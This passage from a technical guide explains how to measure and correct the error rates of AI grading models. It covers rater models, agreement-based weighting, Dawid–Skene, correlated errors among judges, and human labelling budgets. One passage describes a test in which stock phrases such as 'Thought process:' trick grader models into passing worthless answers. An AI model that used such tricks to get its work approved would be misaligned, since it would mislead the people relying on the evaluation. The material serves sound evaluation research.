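A high slope doesn't guarantee useful verdicts. Fisher information measures how much a verdict tells us about an item's quality. When quality rises slightly, the chance of a pass changes at the rate aP(1 − P), where P is the current chance. The variance of the verdict is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives

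information = a²P(1 − P)

The table compares three pass-or-fail graders.

| Grader | Slope | Threshold | Chance of passing an item of quality 0 | Information at quality −3 | At quality 0 | At quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.56 | 0.024 |
| Sharp but lenient | 1.5 | −3 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.024 | 0.0003 |
| Flat | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.019 |

The flat grader isn't informative about work of any quality. The lenient grader is almost as uninformative about work of quality 0, because it passes nearly all of it, but it is very informative about terrible work.

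Information adds up across independent verdicts, and the standard error of the estimated quality is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To estimate an average item's quality with a standard error of 0.5, we would need 8 verdicts from graders like the sharp one, 164 from graders like the lenient one, or 178 from graders like the flat one. AI graders make many of the same mistakes, so the real numbers would be higher.

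The two weak graders need different treatment. If a stricter prompt moved the lenient grader's threshold from −3 to 0 without changing its slope, its information about average items would rise 23-fold. No threshold would help the flat grader, because its information can never exceed a²/4, which is 0.0225. The experiments on prompt wording suggest that a stricter prompt often changes leniency more than discrimination, so a lenient grader that discriminates well may be worth re-prompting.

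Youden's J doesn't reliably distinguish the lenient grader from the flat one, because it depends on which items they grade. If the good items have a quality of 1 and the bad ones −1, J is 0.64 for the sharp grader, 0.04 for the lenient one and 0.15 for the flat one. If the good items were at −2 and the bad ones at −4, the lenient grader's J would be 0.64.

### When a grader approves everything

Estimates from a model with slopes can be seriously wrong for a grader that approves everything. A grader with a slope of 1.5 and a threshold of −3 has a 99% chance of passing an average item, and so does a grader with a slope of 0.3 and a threshold of −15. Only their results on bad items distinguish them. At quality −3, the first grader passes half the items and the second passes 97%.

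If the batch contains no such items, the estimate depends on the prior, the analyst's assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Uto and Ueno use standard normal priors for severity and for the logarithm of the slope. With those priors, if a grader passes all of 100 items whose qualities are known and normally distributed, its most probable slope is about 3 and its most probable threshold about −2.7. A grader that ignores the work would therefore appear unusually discriminating but very lenient, because the priors make extreme thresholds less plausible than high slopes.

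The problem would still show in the grader's information, which is about 0.003 at quality 0 with those estimates. It therefore seems safer to judge graders by their information over the range of quality that matters than by their slopes, and to include some clearly bad items in the batch.

### Modelling the log-odds directly

A language model that answers "pass" may have given that word a probability of 98% or 99.9%, and a bare verdict hides the difference. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use these probabilities. Their graders choose between two answers, A and B, and the model is

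ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·q + b + error

where p is the probability that the grader gives to A, q is the panel's shared preference for A on that item, a is the grader's slope, and b is its offset. The offset represents a lean towards A whatever the answers are like. In a pass-or-fail version it would represent leniency. The full model has further terms for changes in conditions, such as swapping the order of the answers.

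Leniency does much less damage here, because a grader's offset doesn't affect how much information its responses carry about q. Each response carries an information of a²/σ², where a is the slope and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. A lenient grader would still be useful if it were reliably more likely to pass better work. But a grader with a steeper slope can provide less information if its errors are larger. With a slope of 2 and a σ of 4, the information is only 0.25, compared with 1 when both are 1.

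This model also needs several conventions to give a unique answer:

- Ba and colleagues set the geometric mean of the slopes to 1, because doubling every slope and halving every q would change nothing. The slopes are therefore relative to the panel, and a panel of equally flat graders would all get a slope of 1.
- They force the slopes to be positive, because reversing the sign of every slope and every q would also change nothing. A grader that consistently prefers the worse answer would get a slope near 0 rather than a negative one.
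- They pull the slopes towards 1 and the offsets and preferences towards 0. With little data, this makes a flat grader look sharper than it is.

A high slope in this model means a grader follows the panel, which may be wrong. On the five benchmarks Ba and colleagues used, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. If most graders on a panel prefer longer answers, q will partly measure length, and a grader that checks the facts could get the lowest slope.

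### Repeating one grader with altered prompts

A team with one grader can't compare it with a panel, but it can have the grader score the same items several times. Choi and colleagues did this with seven models, using the original prompt and three versions with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They fitted the graded response model to each grader separately, with one quality for each item and a separate slope and set of thresholds for each prompt. They then calculated four metrics:

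- **Prompt consistency** compares how tightly the items that share a score cluster in estimated quality under each prompt. The coefficient of variation across prompts should be at most 0.1.
- **Marginal reliability** is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average squared uncertainty. It should be at least 0.7.
- **The discrimination breadth ratio** takes the gap in median estimated quality between the items with the highest and lowest scores, and divides it by the same gap for human raters.
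- **The Wasserstein distance** measures how far the grader's distribution of estimated qualities is from the human one.

GPT-4o met both cut-offs on six of the 20 criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash on three, Qwen3-235B on two, the two Llama 4 models on one each, and Qwen3-30B on none. The table shows marginal reliability for some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout |
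|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistent with the article | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Assistant replies: correct | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Chat: understandable (yes or no) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Chat: natural, three-point scale | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Chat: natural, five-point scale | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

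The graders in each row scored the same items, so their results can be compared. Gemini's scores for whether summaries matched the article were evidently less dependable than GPT-4o's. More detailed instructions mostly made scores less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but hardly improved marginal reliability.

The 0.7 cut-off is much harder to defend. Choi and colleagues take a lower value to mean that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". By that standard, GPT-4o could not grade naturalness on a three-point scale (0.57) but was excellent at it on a five-point scale (0.95). All seven graders scored below 0.7 on understandability, but that could easily be because the scale was yes-or-no or because nearly all the replies were understandable.

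Zhu objects in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that this reliability, like KR-20, also depends on how varied the graded material is. Varying the prompt helps isolate the grader's contribution but doesn't remove the effect of the material.

High reliability also doesn't prove that a grader discriminates. On six criteria for generated images, all seven graders had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. A grader that scored answers only by length would also give very stable scores when someone added typos to its prompt.

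The two comparisons with humans can miss leniency because Choi and colleagues use a prior that gives quality a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every fit. If a grader adds one point to every score and never reaches the top of the scale, the thresholds absorb the shift and the qualities estimated from its scores don't change. The Wasserstein distance therefore can't detect this kind of leniency, although Choi and colleagues suggest using it for that purpose.

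The breadth ratio also depends on how often a grader uses the ends of the scale. The gap is about 1.3 standard deviations of quality for an error-free grader that gives half the items the top score and half the bottom score, and about 3.9 for one that gives each of those scores to only 5% of items. The ratios in the study ran from 0.86 to 4.40 and were nearly all above 1, possibly because the AI graders gave extreme scores less often than people did, rather than because they saw larger differences in quality.

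### Comparing scores with human scores

Teams with human scores have a simpler option, which is to fit a straight line that predicts the grader's score from the human one:

grader's score = intercept + slope × human score

The slope is the average rise in the grader's score for each extra point the human gives. It equals the correlation multiplied by the grader's standard deviation and divided by the human's standard deviation. In the first example of four graders, the slope is 1 for both the accurate grader and the one that adds two points, 0.5 for the one that compresses the scale, and 0 for the one that approves everything.

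The regression slope and the slope in a rater model measure different things. The squeezing grader has a regression slope of only 0.5, but it ranks every item correctly, so its slope in a rater model would be very high. A noisy grader can have a regression slope of 1 and still rank items badly. Reporting the correlation alongside the regression slope distinguishes these cases.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, five graders scored 258 English learners' essays on six traits, using five levels. Three were language models, and two were versions of a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers. The slopes of their scores against the human labels ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 overall, and from 0.14 to 0.54 on individual traits. The human labels were in the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, but no grader used those levels in more than 4.2%.

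Raising every score by one level made the scores more accurate but didn't fix their compression. One version of the classifier went from matching 13.4% of the labels exactly to matching 50.4%. But apart from a small effect at the top of the scale, the slope stayed the same, so the scores of the strongest and weakest essays were still too close together.

A slope can also be above 1. In Asjad's small comparison on decompiled code, the AI grader spread its scores more widely than the human did. For clarity of names, the gap between its scores for raw and tidied code was about 1.4 times the human's.

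### How noisy human scores imitate compression

Random errors in the human scores can lower the slope below 1 even when the grader doesn't compress scores. Suppose true quality and the human's errors each have a standard deviation of one point. Essays that the human scored two points above the mean then have a true quality that averages only one point above it, because the human overrated many of them (regression to the mean). An accurate grader would score these essays one point above the mean on average, so its slope would be 0.5. In general, an accurate grader's slope equals the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. The grader's own random errors scatter the points around the line but don't lower the slope, provided they are unrelated to the human's errors.

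For the learner essays, regressing one human rater's scores on the other's gave a slope of 0.50, so a single human score had a reliability of about 0.5. The graders' slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 were measured against labels based on the average of two raters, which should have a reliability of about 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. An accurate grader would therefore have had a slope of about 0.67 rather than 1. Dividing the graders' slopes by 0.67 corrects them to roughly 0.43 to 0.66. This correction ignores the rounding of the labels and assumes that the two raters' errors were independent, but the graders do seem to compress their scores, though less than the raw slopes would imply.

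The same problem affects comparisons of spread. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI and human scores for research proposals. In one funding call with 524 applications, the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.82, while most of the AI graders had one between 0.23 and 0.49. Much of this gap may be noise in the human scores, because the reviewers' agreement with one another averaged only 0.24 across the calls. If this is the correlation between two reviewers of the same application, and 0.82 is the spread of single reviews, true differences in quality would have a standard deviation of only about 0.4. Several of the AI graders would then be compressing the scale only slightly, or not at all.

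A second human rater makes it possible to correct for this. If we sort essays by rater 1's scores, rater 2's errors are independent of that sorting, so rater 2's average for the top group is a fair estimate of its true quality. In the example with equal errors, the essays that rater 1 put two points above average would get about one point above average from both rater 2 and an accurate grader, so the apparent compression disappears. The corresponding formula is

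corrected slope = slope of the grader on rater 1/slope of rater 2 on rater 1

which gives 0.5/0.5, or 1, for the accurate grader.

Sunkavalli's check on English essays works on this principle. It found compression on two of the four essay sets, none on a third and the reverse on the fourth. On set 1, all 11 graders became harsher relative to rater 2 as the essays got better, by a median of 0.72 points on a 5-point range. All 11 did the same on set 7, by a median of 3.28 points on a 12-point range. Rater 1's scores showed the opposite pattern on both sets, as regression to the mean predicts, so noise in the human scores can't explain the graders' compression.

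On set 8, which contained long narratives, the graders instead became more generous as the essays improved, by a median of 2.04 points on a range of 25. The same models can therefore compress the scores on one set of essays and stretch them on another, so a team would need to run the check on its own material before correcting for either. Even a modest sample with two independent human scores per item would be more useful for this check than a larger sample with one.

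## Can graders be checked against one another without an answer key?

A team with no human scores can still compare its graders with one another. Graders that respond to quality should tend to agree, while a grader that ignores quality should agree with the others less. This comparison catches a grader whose errors differ from the others', but it fails when several graders make the same mistake, as AI graders often do.

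### Agreement with the rest of the panel

The simplest check is to correlate each grader's scores with every other grader's scores on the same items and average the results. Correlation is safer than the share of identical verdicts, which is high for any two graders that approve nearly everything.

A low average correlation with the other graders suggests that a grader is weak. If graders' errors are independent and their scores rise linearly with quality, the correlation between two graders equals the product of their correlations with true quality. Two good graders that each correlate with quality at 0.8 will correlate with each other at 0.64, while a weak grader that correlates with quality at 0.2 will correlate with each of them at only 0.16.

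In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) weighted each grader in proportion to its average agreement with the panel. Their panel of four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Claude Haiku and a Gemini Flash) scored 900 responses to coding and summarisation tasks. To test this weighting, they added three broken graders: one gave random scores, one gave everything the same score, and one gave low scores to good work and high scores to bad. In another test they added six random graders instead. The table shows how well the combined scores correlated with an automatic measure of each response's similarity to a reference answer.

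| Panel | Plain average | Weighted by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four models | 0.238 | 0.246 |
| Four models and the three broken graders | 0.126 | 0.228 |
| Four models and six random graders | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The rule gave the broken graders almost no weight because their average agreement was zero or below, compared with 0.07 to 0.18 for the four models. Six random graders did no harm either, although they outnumbered the real ones, because random scores don't agree with one another.

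The rule had much less effect on a realistic weak grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its scores had almost no correlation with the reference measure (−0.04), yet its weight fell only from 25% to 18%, and the combined score hardly improved. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been better than the correlation suggests, because similarity to a reference answer is a crude measure of quality. Still, the test shows that the rule removes obviously broken graders, but these results give little reason to expect it to remove mediocre ones.

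Apartsin and Aperstein also found a case where the rule fails. When five bad graders that shared one systematic error were added to the four models, the five agreed with one another, the rule gave them all the weight, and the resulting ranking was reversed.

Even without such a coalition, correlation misses leniency, and comparing the graders' averages shows only which graders are lenient relative to the rest.

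### Estimating error rates from votes alone

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a more ambitious method estimates each grader's TPR and TNR without any gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025), a university lecture, describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. If we knew the true labels, we could work out each grader's error rates, and if we knew the error rates, we could infer the labels. The method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

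1. Guess each item's label by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as gold labels, and calculate the share of good items and each grader's TPR and TNR.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An item with a 70% probability of being good counts as 0.7 of a good item and 0.3 of a bad one.

Step 3 starts from the overall odds that an item is good, g/(1 − g), and adjusts them for each vote. A pass multiplies the odds by TPR/(1 − TNR), and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/TNR. For the typical code-feedback grader, with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.28, while a rejection divides them by 6.25. A lenient grader's rare rejections therefore count for much more than its approvals. A grader that approves everything multiplies the odds by 1, so it has no influence.

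The method needs at least three graders. With two graders, it has to estimate five quantities (two rates for each grader and the share of good items), but the frequencies of the four possible vote combinations provide only three independent numbers. With three graders, it has to estimate seven quantities and has seven independent numbers to work from.

Even then, the votes can't show which of the two groups of items is the good one. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" and changing every error rate to match gives an equally good fit to the votes. Ba and colleagues choose the labeling that agrees better with the majority vote, which assumes that most graders are right more often than not.

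Multiplying the adjustments together is valid only if the graders' errors are independent given the true label. Among bad items, for example, one grader must be equally likely to pass an item whether or not another grader passed it.

### Four lenient graders and one accurate one

Suppose five graders judge 100 items, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. One grader is always right. The other four pass all the good items and 30 of the bad ones, so each has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.25. If all four pass the same 30 bad items, the votes are:

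| Items | Four lenient graders | Accurate grader | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 good | pass | pass | pass |
| 30 bad | pass | reject | pass |
| 10 bad | reject | reject | reject |

Majority voting labels 90 items as good. Measured against those labels, the lenient graders appear perfect. The accurate grader appears to have rejected 30 of the 90 good items, so its estimated TPR is 0.67. When the method recalculates the labels, the four lenient graders outvote the accurate one and the labels stay the same. The method then stops after one round, with the accurate grader wrongly rated as harsh.

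If each lenient grader makes the same number of mistakes but independently, majority voting does just as badly at first, still passing about 30 of the 40 bad items. But the lenient graders now often disagree about bad items, which the method can use. If each combination of votes occurs as often as expected, the accurate grader's estimated TPR rises over successive rounds from 0.67 to 0.71, 0.76 and 0.81, and eventually approaches 1.

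| | True value | Estimate with shared mistakes | Estimate with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of the accurate grader | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| TNR of the accurate grader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TPR of each lenient grader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNR of each lenient grader | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Share of good items | 60% | 90% | 60% |

The method therefore works even when four of the five graders are lenient, unless they make the same mistakes. A better starting guess wouldn't help much when mistakes are shared, because the wrong answer fits the votes better than the truth does. If four graders with a TNR of 0.25 erred independently, they would all give the same verdict on only about 32% of bad items. They gave the same verdict on all 40, so the best explanation under the independence assumption is that they were right.

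Correlation with the panel fails in the same way. When the lenient graders share their mistakes, each one's average correlation with its peers is 0.85, compared with 0.41 for the accurate grader.

### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real graders depart from independence. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. For each pair of graders, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If k graders have an average error correlation of r, then

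effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine graders count as nine votes if their errors are independent (r = 0) and as one vote if their errors are identical (r = 1). Kohli's nine graders had an average correlation of 0.391, so they count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. As the number of graders, k, grows, the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)r) approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of similarly correlated graders would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

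The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli simulated nine graders with the same individual error rates but independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The nine actual graders all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right well over 99% of the time.

Some of this correlation could come from the items, since a hard item makes every grader more likely to err. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, and this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Using ten groups explained 13.5%. But items can be hard for models without dividing people, so difficulty may explain more of the shortfall than this. People also disagreed on many of the items, and a "wrong" answer to one of those may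 be a defensible minority view. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Dawid–Skene's labels were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote, though it gained 0.8 points on a dataset with two possible answers. Choosing graders from different companies also helped little. Error correlations were about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs were all between graders from different families. This weakens the case for Apartsin and Aperstein's advice to use a variety of vendors as protection against shared errors.

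Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations between 0.944 and 0.972 for repeated runs of Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten graders, five open-weight models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten worth 3.51 independent votes. The table compares three panels on a common set of 400 pairs, so its figure for these graders is slightly different.

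| Panel | Average accuracy of one grader | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight graders | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight graders | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

(Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong, which affected 13% of pairs for the ten-grader panel.)

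The three frontier graders made few errors, but their errors often coincided. They had the fewest effective votes and the highest majority accuracy, so the number of effective votes is a poor guide to which panel is best. It is more useful for judging how much confidence to place in the graders' agreement. In one set of simulated comparisons between good and bad responses, treating all ten graders' votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of cases, compared with 52% when treating each pair of responses as one observation.

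Calculating effective votes requires gold labels, because without them nobody can distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes this point about agreement in general. Models may agree because each reasoned to the same answer, because the test questions were in their training data, or because their training gave them the same habits, and their agreement looks the same in all three cases. A team therefore can't confirm the assumption behind Dawid–Skene from the votes alone.

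### Ranking systems with graders of unknown quality

Some conclusions hold even when the graders' accuracy is unknown. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when graders' scores are enough to rank the systems that produced the work. It assumes unlimited data, so the graders' unknown error rates are the only obstacle.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, one weak grader can be enough to rank systems. If J is positive and the grader has the same TPR and TNR for every system, the pass rate rises linearly with the true share of good items, so a better system always gets a higher pass rate. If each grader treats only its own answers differently, two graders and at least four systems are enough.

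However, the true shares remain unknown. In the earlier example of a system update, the pass rates were 94.4% and 91.8%. A lenient grader would report those rates if the true shares were 92.5% and 80%, and a perfect grader would report them if they were the true shares. The first version of the system is better either way, by 12.5 percentage points if the grader is lenient and by 2.6 if it is perfect.

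With three or more score levels, even the order can be impossible to recover. Suppose a grader scores 100 answers from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | 1s | 2s | 3s | Average if the grader is accurate | Average if it gives a 1 to half the answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| System B | 40 | 0 | 60 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

If the grader is accurate, system B is better. If it gives a 1 to half the answers that deserve a 2, all of system A's 1s should have been 2s, and system A is better. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so collecting more scores from this grader won't show which is correct. Large differences between systems are more reliable because fewer plausible patterns of error could reverse them.

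These results support using pass-or-fail verdicts when a team only needs to rank systems. But they depend on the grader treating systems alike, and Fiedler's measurements showed that J can differ enough between two models' answers to reverse their ranking.

Vossler and colleagues use only how often each grader gives each score. Dawid–Skene also uses which items the graders agree on, so it can estimate error rates and true shares, which can't be estimated from pass rates alone. These estimates depend on the independence assumption.

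### Modelling the shared errors

Several researchers have tried to relax that assumption. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that scores reflect both quality and other influences that several graders share, such as a preference for long answers. It looks for factors that explain the correlations between graders' scores, and treats one of them as quality.

The method works when it correctly picks which shared pattern represents quality. One version picks the strongest by default. In the example with four lenient graders, the strongest pattern is their common verdict, so this default would probably make the same mistake as Dawid–Skene. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when the default is in doubt.

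One of their tests examined shared leniency directly by giving a panel worthless answers containing stock phrases such as "Thought process:", which can trick graders into approving. Even though the graders had the correct answers, their majority vote accepted 67.4% of the answers with that phrase, while CARE accepted none. CARE also accepted none of the answers that used a lone semicolon, but it still accepted 37% to 50% of those that used four other tricks.

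CARE's results on ordinary data are mixed. On one dataset of paired chatbot replies, it chose the better reply 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for majority voting and 55.1% for Dawid–Skene. But CARE has two versions, and on another dataset one was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, which was worse than majority voting. A team without labels might not know which version to choose.

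Another approach, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), adds a term for each pair of graders that makes their joint approval more or less likely than if they voted independently. If two graders nearly always vote together, the second vote adds little. The most flexible version lets these terms differ between good and bad items, which would suit graders that agree on good work and share only some of their mistakes on bad work.

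They show how much the links can matter with an artificial example of three graders. Given the correct TPR and TNR for each grader, the independence formula puts the probability that an item is good at 97%, while the full model puts it at 4%. Two of the three graders in this example are worse than chance, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical. The results with six real models are more persuasive:

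| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Model with links between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

All three methods worked without labels. The gains are larger than any Kohli obtained by reweighting votes, which suggests that the pattern of agreement contains information that simpler methods do not use. But the model with links needs more data, and these figures come from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items. The comparison also leaves out the best single grader, which beat the whole panel on three of Kohli's four datasets.

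### Small sets of items

Many evaluations have only a few hundred items, too few to fit an elaborate model of grader errors. Even ordinary Dawid–Skene is hard to fit when graders use a scale, because it has to estimate a table for each grader showing how often work of each true level gets each score. On a five-point scale, each table has 25 cells.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) instead uses the graded response model, which needs only five numbers per grader, a slope and four thresholds. On sets of 50 summaries, AGORA's combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.550 with human ratings, compared with 0.529 for Dawid–Skene and 0.526 for a plain average. The improvement is small but consistent. Across 60 random panels of five graders, AGORA beat Dawid–Skene on 50-item sets in at least 98% of cases on both datasets tested.

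AGORA is also better suited to finding flat graders than a model whose prior favours typical slopes. Its prior pulls each slope towards zero unless the scores support a higher value, and it does not restrict the thresholds in this way. A grader that approves everything should therefore get a slope near zero, whereas Uto and Ueno's priors can give it a misleadingly high one.

Ahn also proposes a quick test of whether reweighting is worthwhile. It takes each grader's average correlation with its peers and divides the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. Across the 60 panels, AGORA's advantage over a plain average tended to be larger when this ratio was higher (rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.61 on the two datasets). This makes sense, because weights can't help much if all the graders agree with one another equally well. But equal agreement could mean the graders are equally good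 or equally misled, and AGORA, like Dawid–Skene, treats errors as independent once quality is known.

### Which faults can peer comparison find?

The table sets out what to expect from the two basic methods when the other graders are reasonably good, except where it says otherwise.

| Fault | Correlation with other graders | Dawid–Skene on pass-or-fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives random scores | Finds it | Finds it |
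| Gives everything the same verdict | Finds it | Finds it |
| Prefers bad work to good | Finds it | Finds it |
| Adds a constant to every score | Misses it | Finds it if the grader passes bad items that the others reject |
| Shares its mistakes with most of the panel | Misses it and makes accurate graders look weak | Misses it and makes accurate graders look harsh |
| Shares its mistakes with the whole panel | Misses it | Misses it |

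A grader that disagrees with the panel may therefore be the worst member or the best one, and removing it on that evidence alone would be a mistake. A person can usually find out which it is by checking a few of the disputed items. In the example with four lenient graders, a person who checked ten of the 30 disputed items would find that all ten were bad and that the outlier was right about them.

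When every grader on a panel makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to reveal it. In Kohli's study, about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong, so a person checking a panel's work should also look at some of the items on which every grader agreed.

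## How many human labels does it take to measure and correct a grader?

Comparing graders with one another can't reveal a mistake that they all make, so at some point a person has to label some of the work. How many labels this takes depends mainly on how common bad items are, because only bad items provide any information about a grader's TNR. If a person labels m bad items, the 95% margin of error on the TNR is about

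1.96 × √(TNR(1 − TNR)/m)

The margin of error is widest when the TNR is 0.5. Measuring it to within 10 points then takes 96 bad items, and to within 5 points takes 384. If 7.5% of the work is bad, as in the code-feedback study by Jain and colleagues, a person would have to label about 1,280 random items to find 96 bad ones. For a TNR near 0.25, the same 10-point margin takes 72 bad items, or about 960 random ones. Most of those 960 would be good items, enough to measure a TPR of 0.96 to within 1.3 points, even though the TPR needs fewer labels than the TNR.

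Labelling is slow when someone has to read code or check facts. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the feedback from five systems took 200 person-hours, or about 2.4 minutes per comment for some 5,060 comments. At that pace, 960 labels would take about 38 hours.

### Searching where bad items are likely

A team can reduce the number of labels it needs by sampling at a higher rate where bad items are common, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose the grader with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 has graded 10,000 items, of which 750 are bad. About a third of the items it rejected are bad, compared with 6% of those it passed. A person then labels 100 rejected items and 300 passed ones.

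| | Items in the batch | Labelled | Bad items found | Items each label stands for | Estimated bad items in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the grader | 558 | 100 | 34 | 5.6 | 190 |
| Passed by the grader | 9,442 | 300 | 18 | 31.5 | 567 |

The grader rejected 34 of the 52 bad items found, but this raw TNR of 65% is far too high because the person deliberately oversampled rejected items. Weighting each label by the number of items it represents gives an estimate of 190/757, or 25%. The margin of error is about 10 points, which would take 960 labels to achieve with random sampling instead of 400. Most of the labels still have to go to passed items, because most of the bad work is there and each bad item found there carries a large weight.

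Other graders' rejections can guide the search too, but every item needs some chance of selection. In Jain and colleagues' data, all 14 graders passed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. A team that labelled only items with at least one rejection would miss those failures and measure a TNR of 25% as 34%. Planting flaws avoids the search, but a TNR measured on planted flaws may not hold for natural ones.

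### Mistakes in the human labels

When bad items are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the TNR. Suppose people label all 10,000 items and wrongly mark 2% of the good ones as bad. That adds 185 good items to the 750 bad ones. A strong grader with a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.90 would correctly pass nearly all of those 185, but those passes would be counted as errors, so its TNR would appear to be 72%. Getting a second opinion on every item marked bad would help, and fewer than a tenth of the items would need one. Adding more labels of the same quality wouldn't help.

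The opposite mistake does less damage if it is random. If people overlooked a random fifth of the bad items, the grader's TPR would appear to be 97.6% instead of 99%, and its TNR wouldn't change. But people probably overlook subtle errors most often, and a grader may miss the same ones. The bad items that people catch would then be the easy ones, and the TNR would look too high. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, assuming that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure.

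### Recovering the true share of good work

Someone who knows a grader's error rates can solve the earlier pass-rate formula for the true share of good items:

g = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI graders. In the earlier system-update example, it recovers the true pass rates of 92.5% and 80% from the lenient grader's 94.4% and 91.8%.

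The correction divides by J, which is 0.21 here, so it also multiplies the standard error by almost five. The observed fall of 2.6 points becomes the true fall of 12.5, but this is still only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the correction removes the bias without adding evidence that the system got worse.

That calculation assumes that the error rates are known exactly. When they come from labels, they add uncertainty of their own, and Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

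[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁]/J²

where P is the pass rate on n graded items, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good items. With mostly good work, mistakes in the TPR matter far more than mistakes in the TNR. If 92.5% of items are good and J is 0.21, an error of one point in the TPR moves the estimate by 4.4 points, while the same error in the TNR moves it by less than 0.4. A team that wants to know whether its grader catches errors therefore needs bad items, but one that wants to correct a high pass rate needs mainly good ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the rough error rates to decide how to split the rest.

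Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts from the human labels instead:

estimate = share of good items among those labelled + λ × (pass rate on all items − pass rate on labelled items)

If the grader passes more of the labelled items than of the whole batch, the labelled sample was probably better than average, so the estimate goes down. λ sets how much the grader's verdicts affect the estimate. Fiedler points out that the best λ shrinks to zero as J does, so a useless grader doesn't make the estimate worse.

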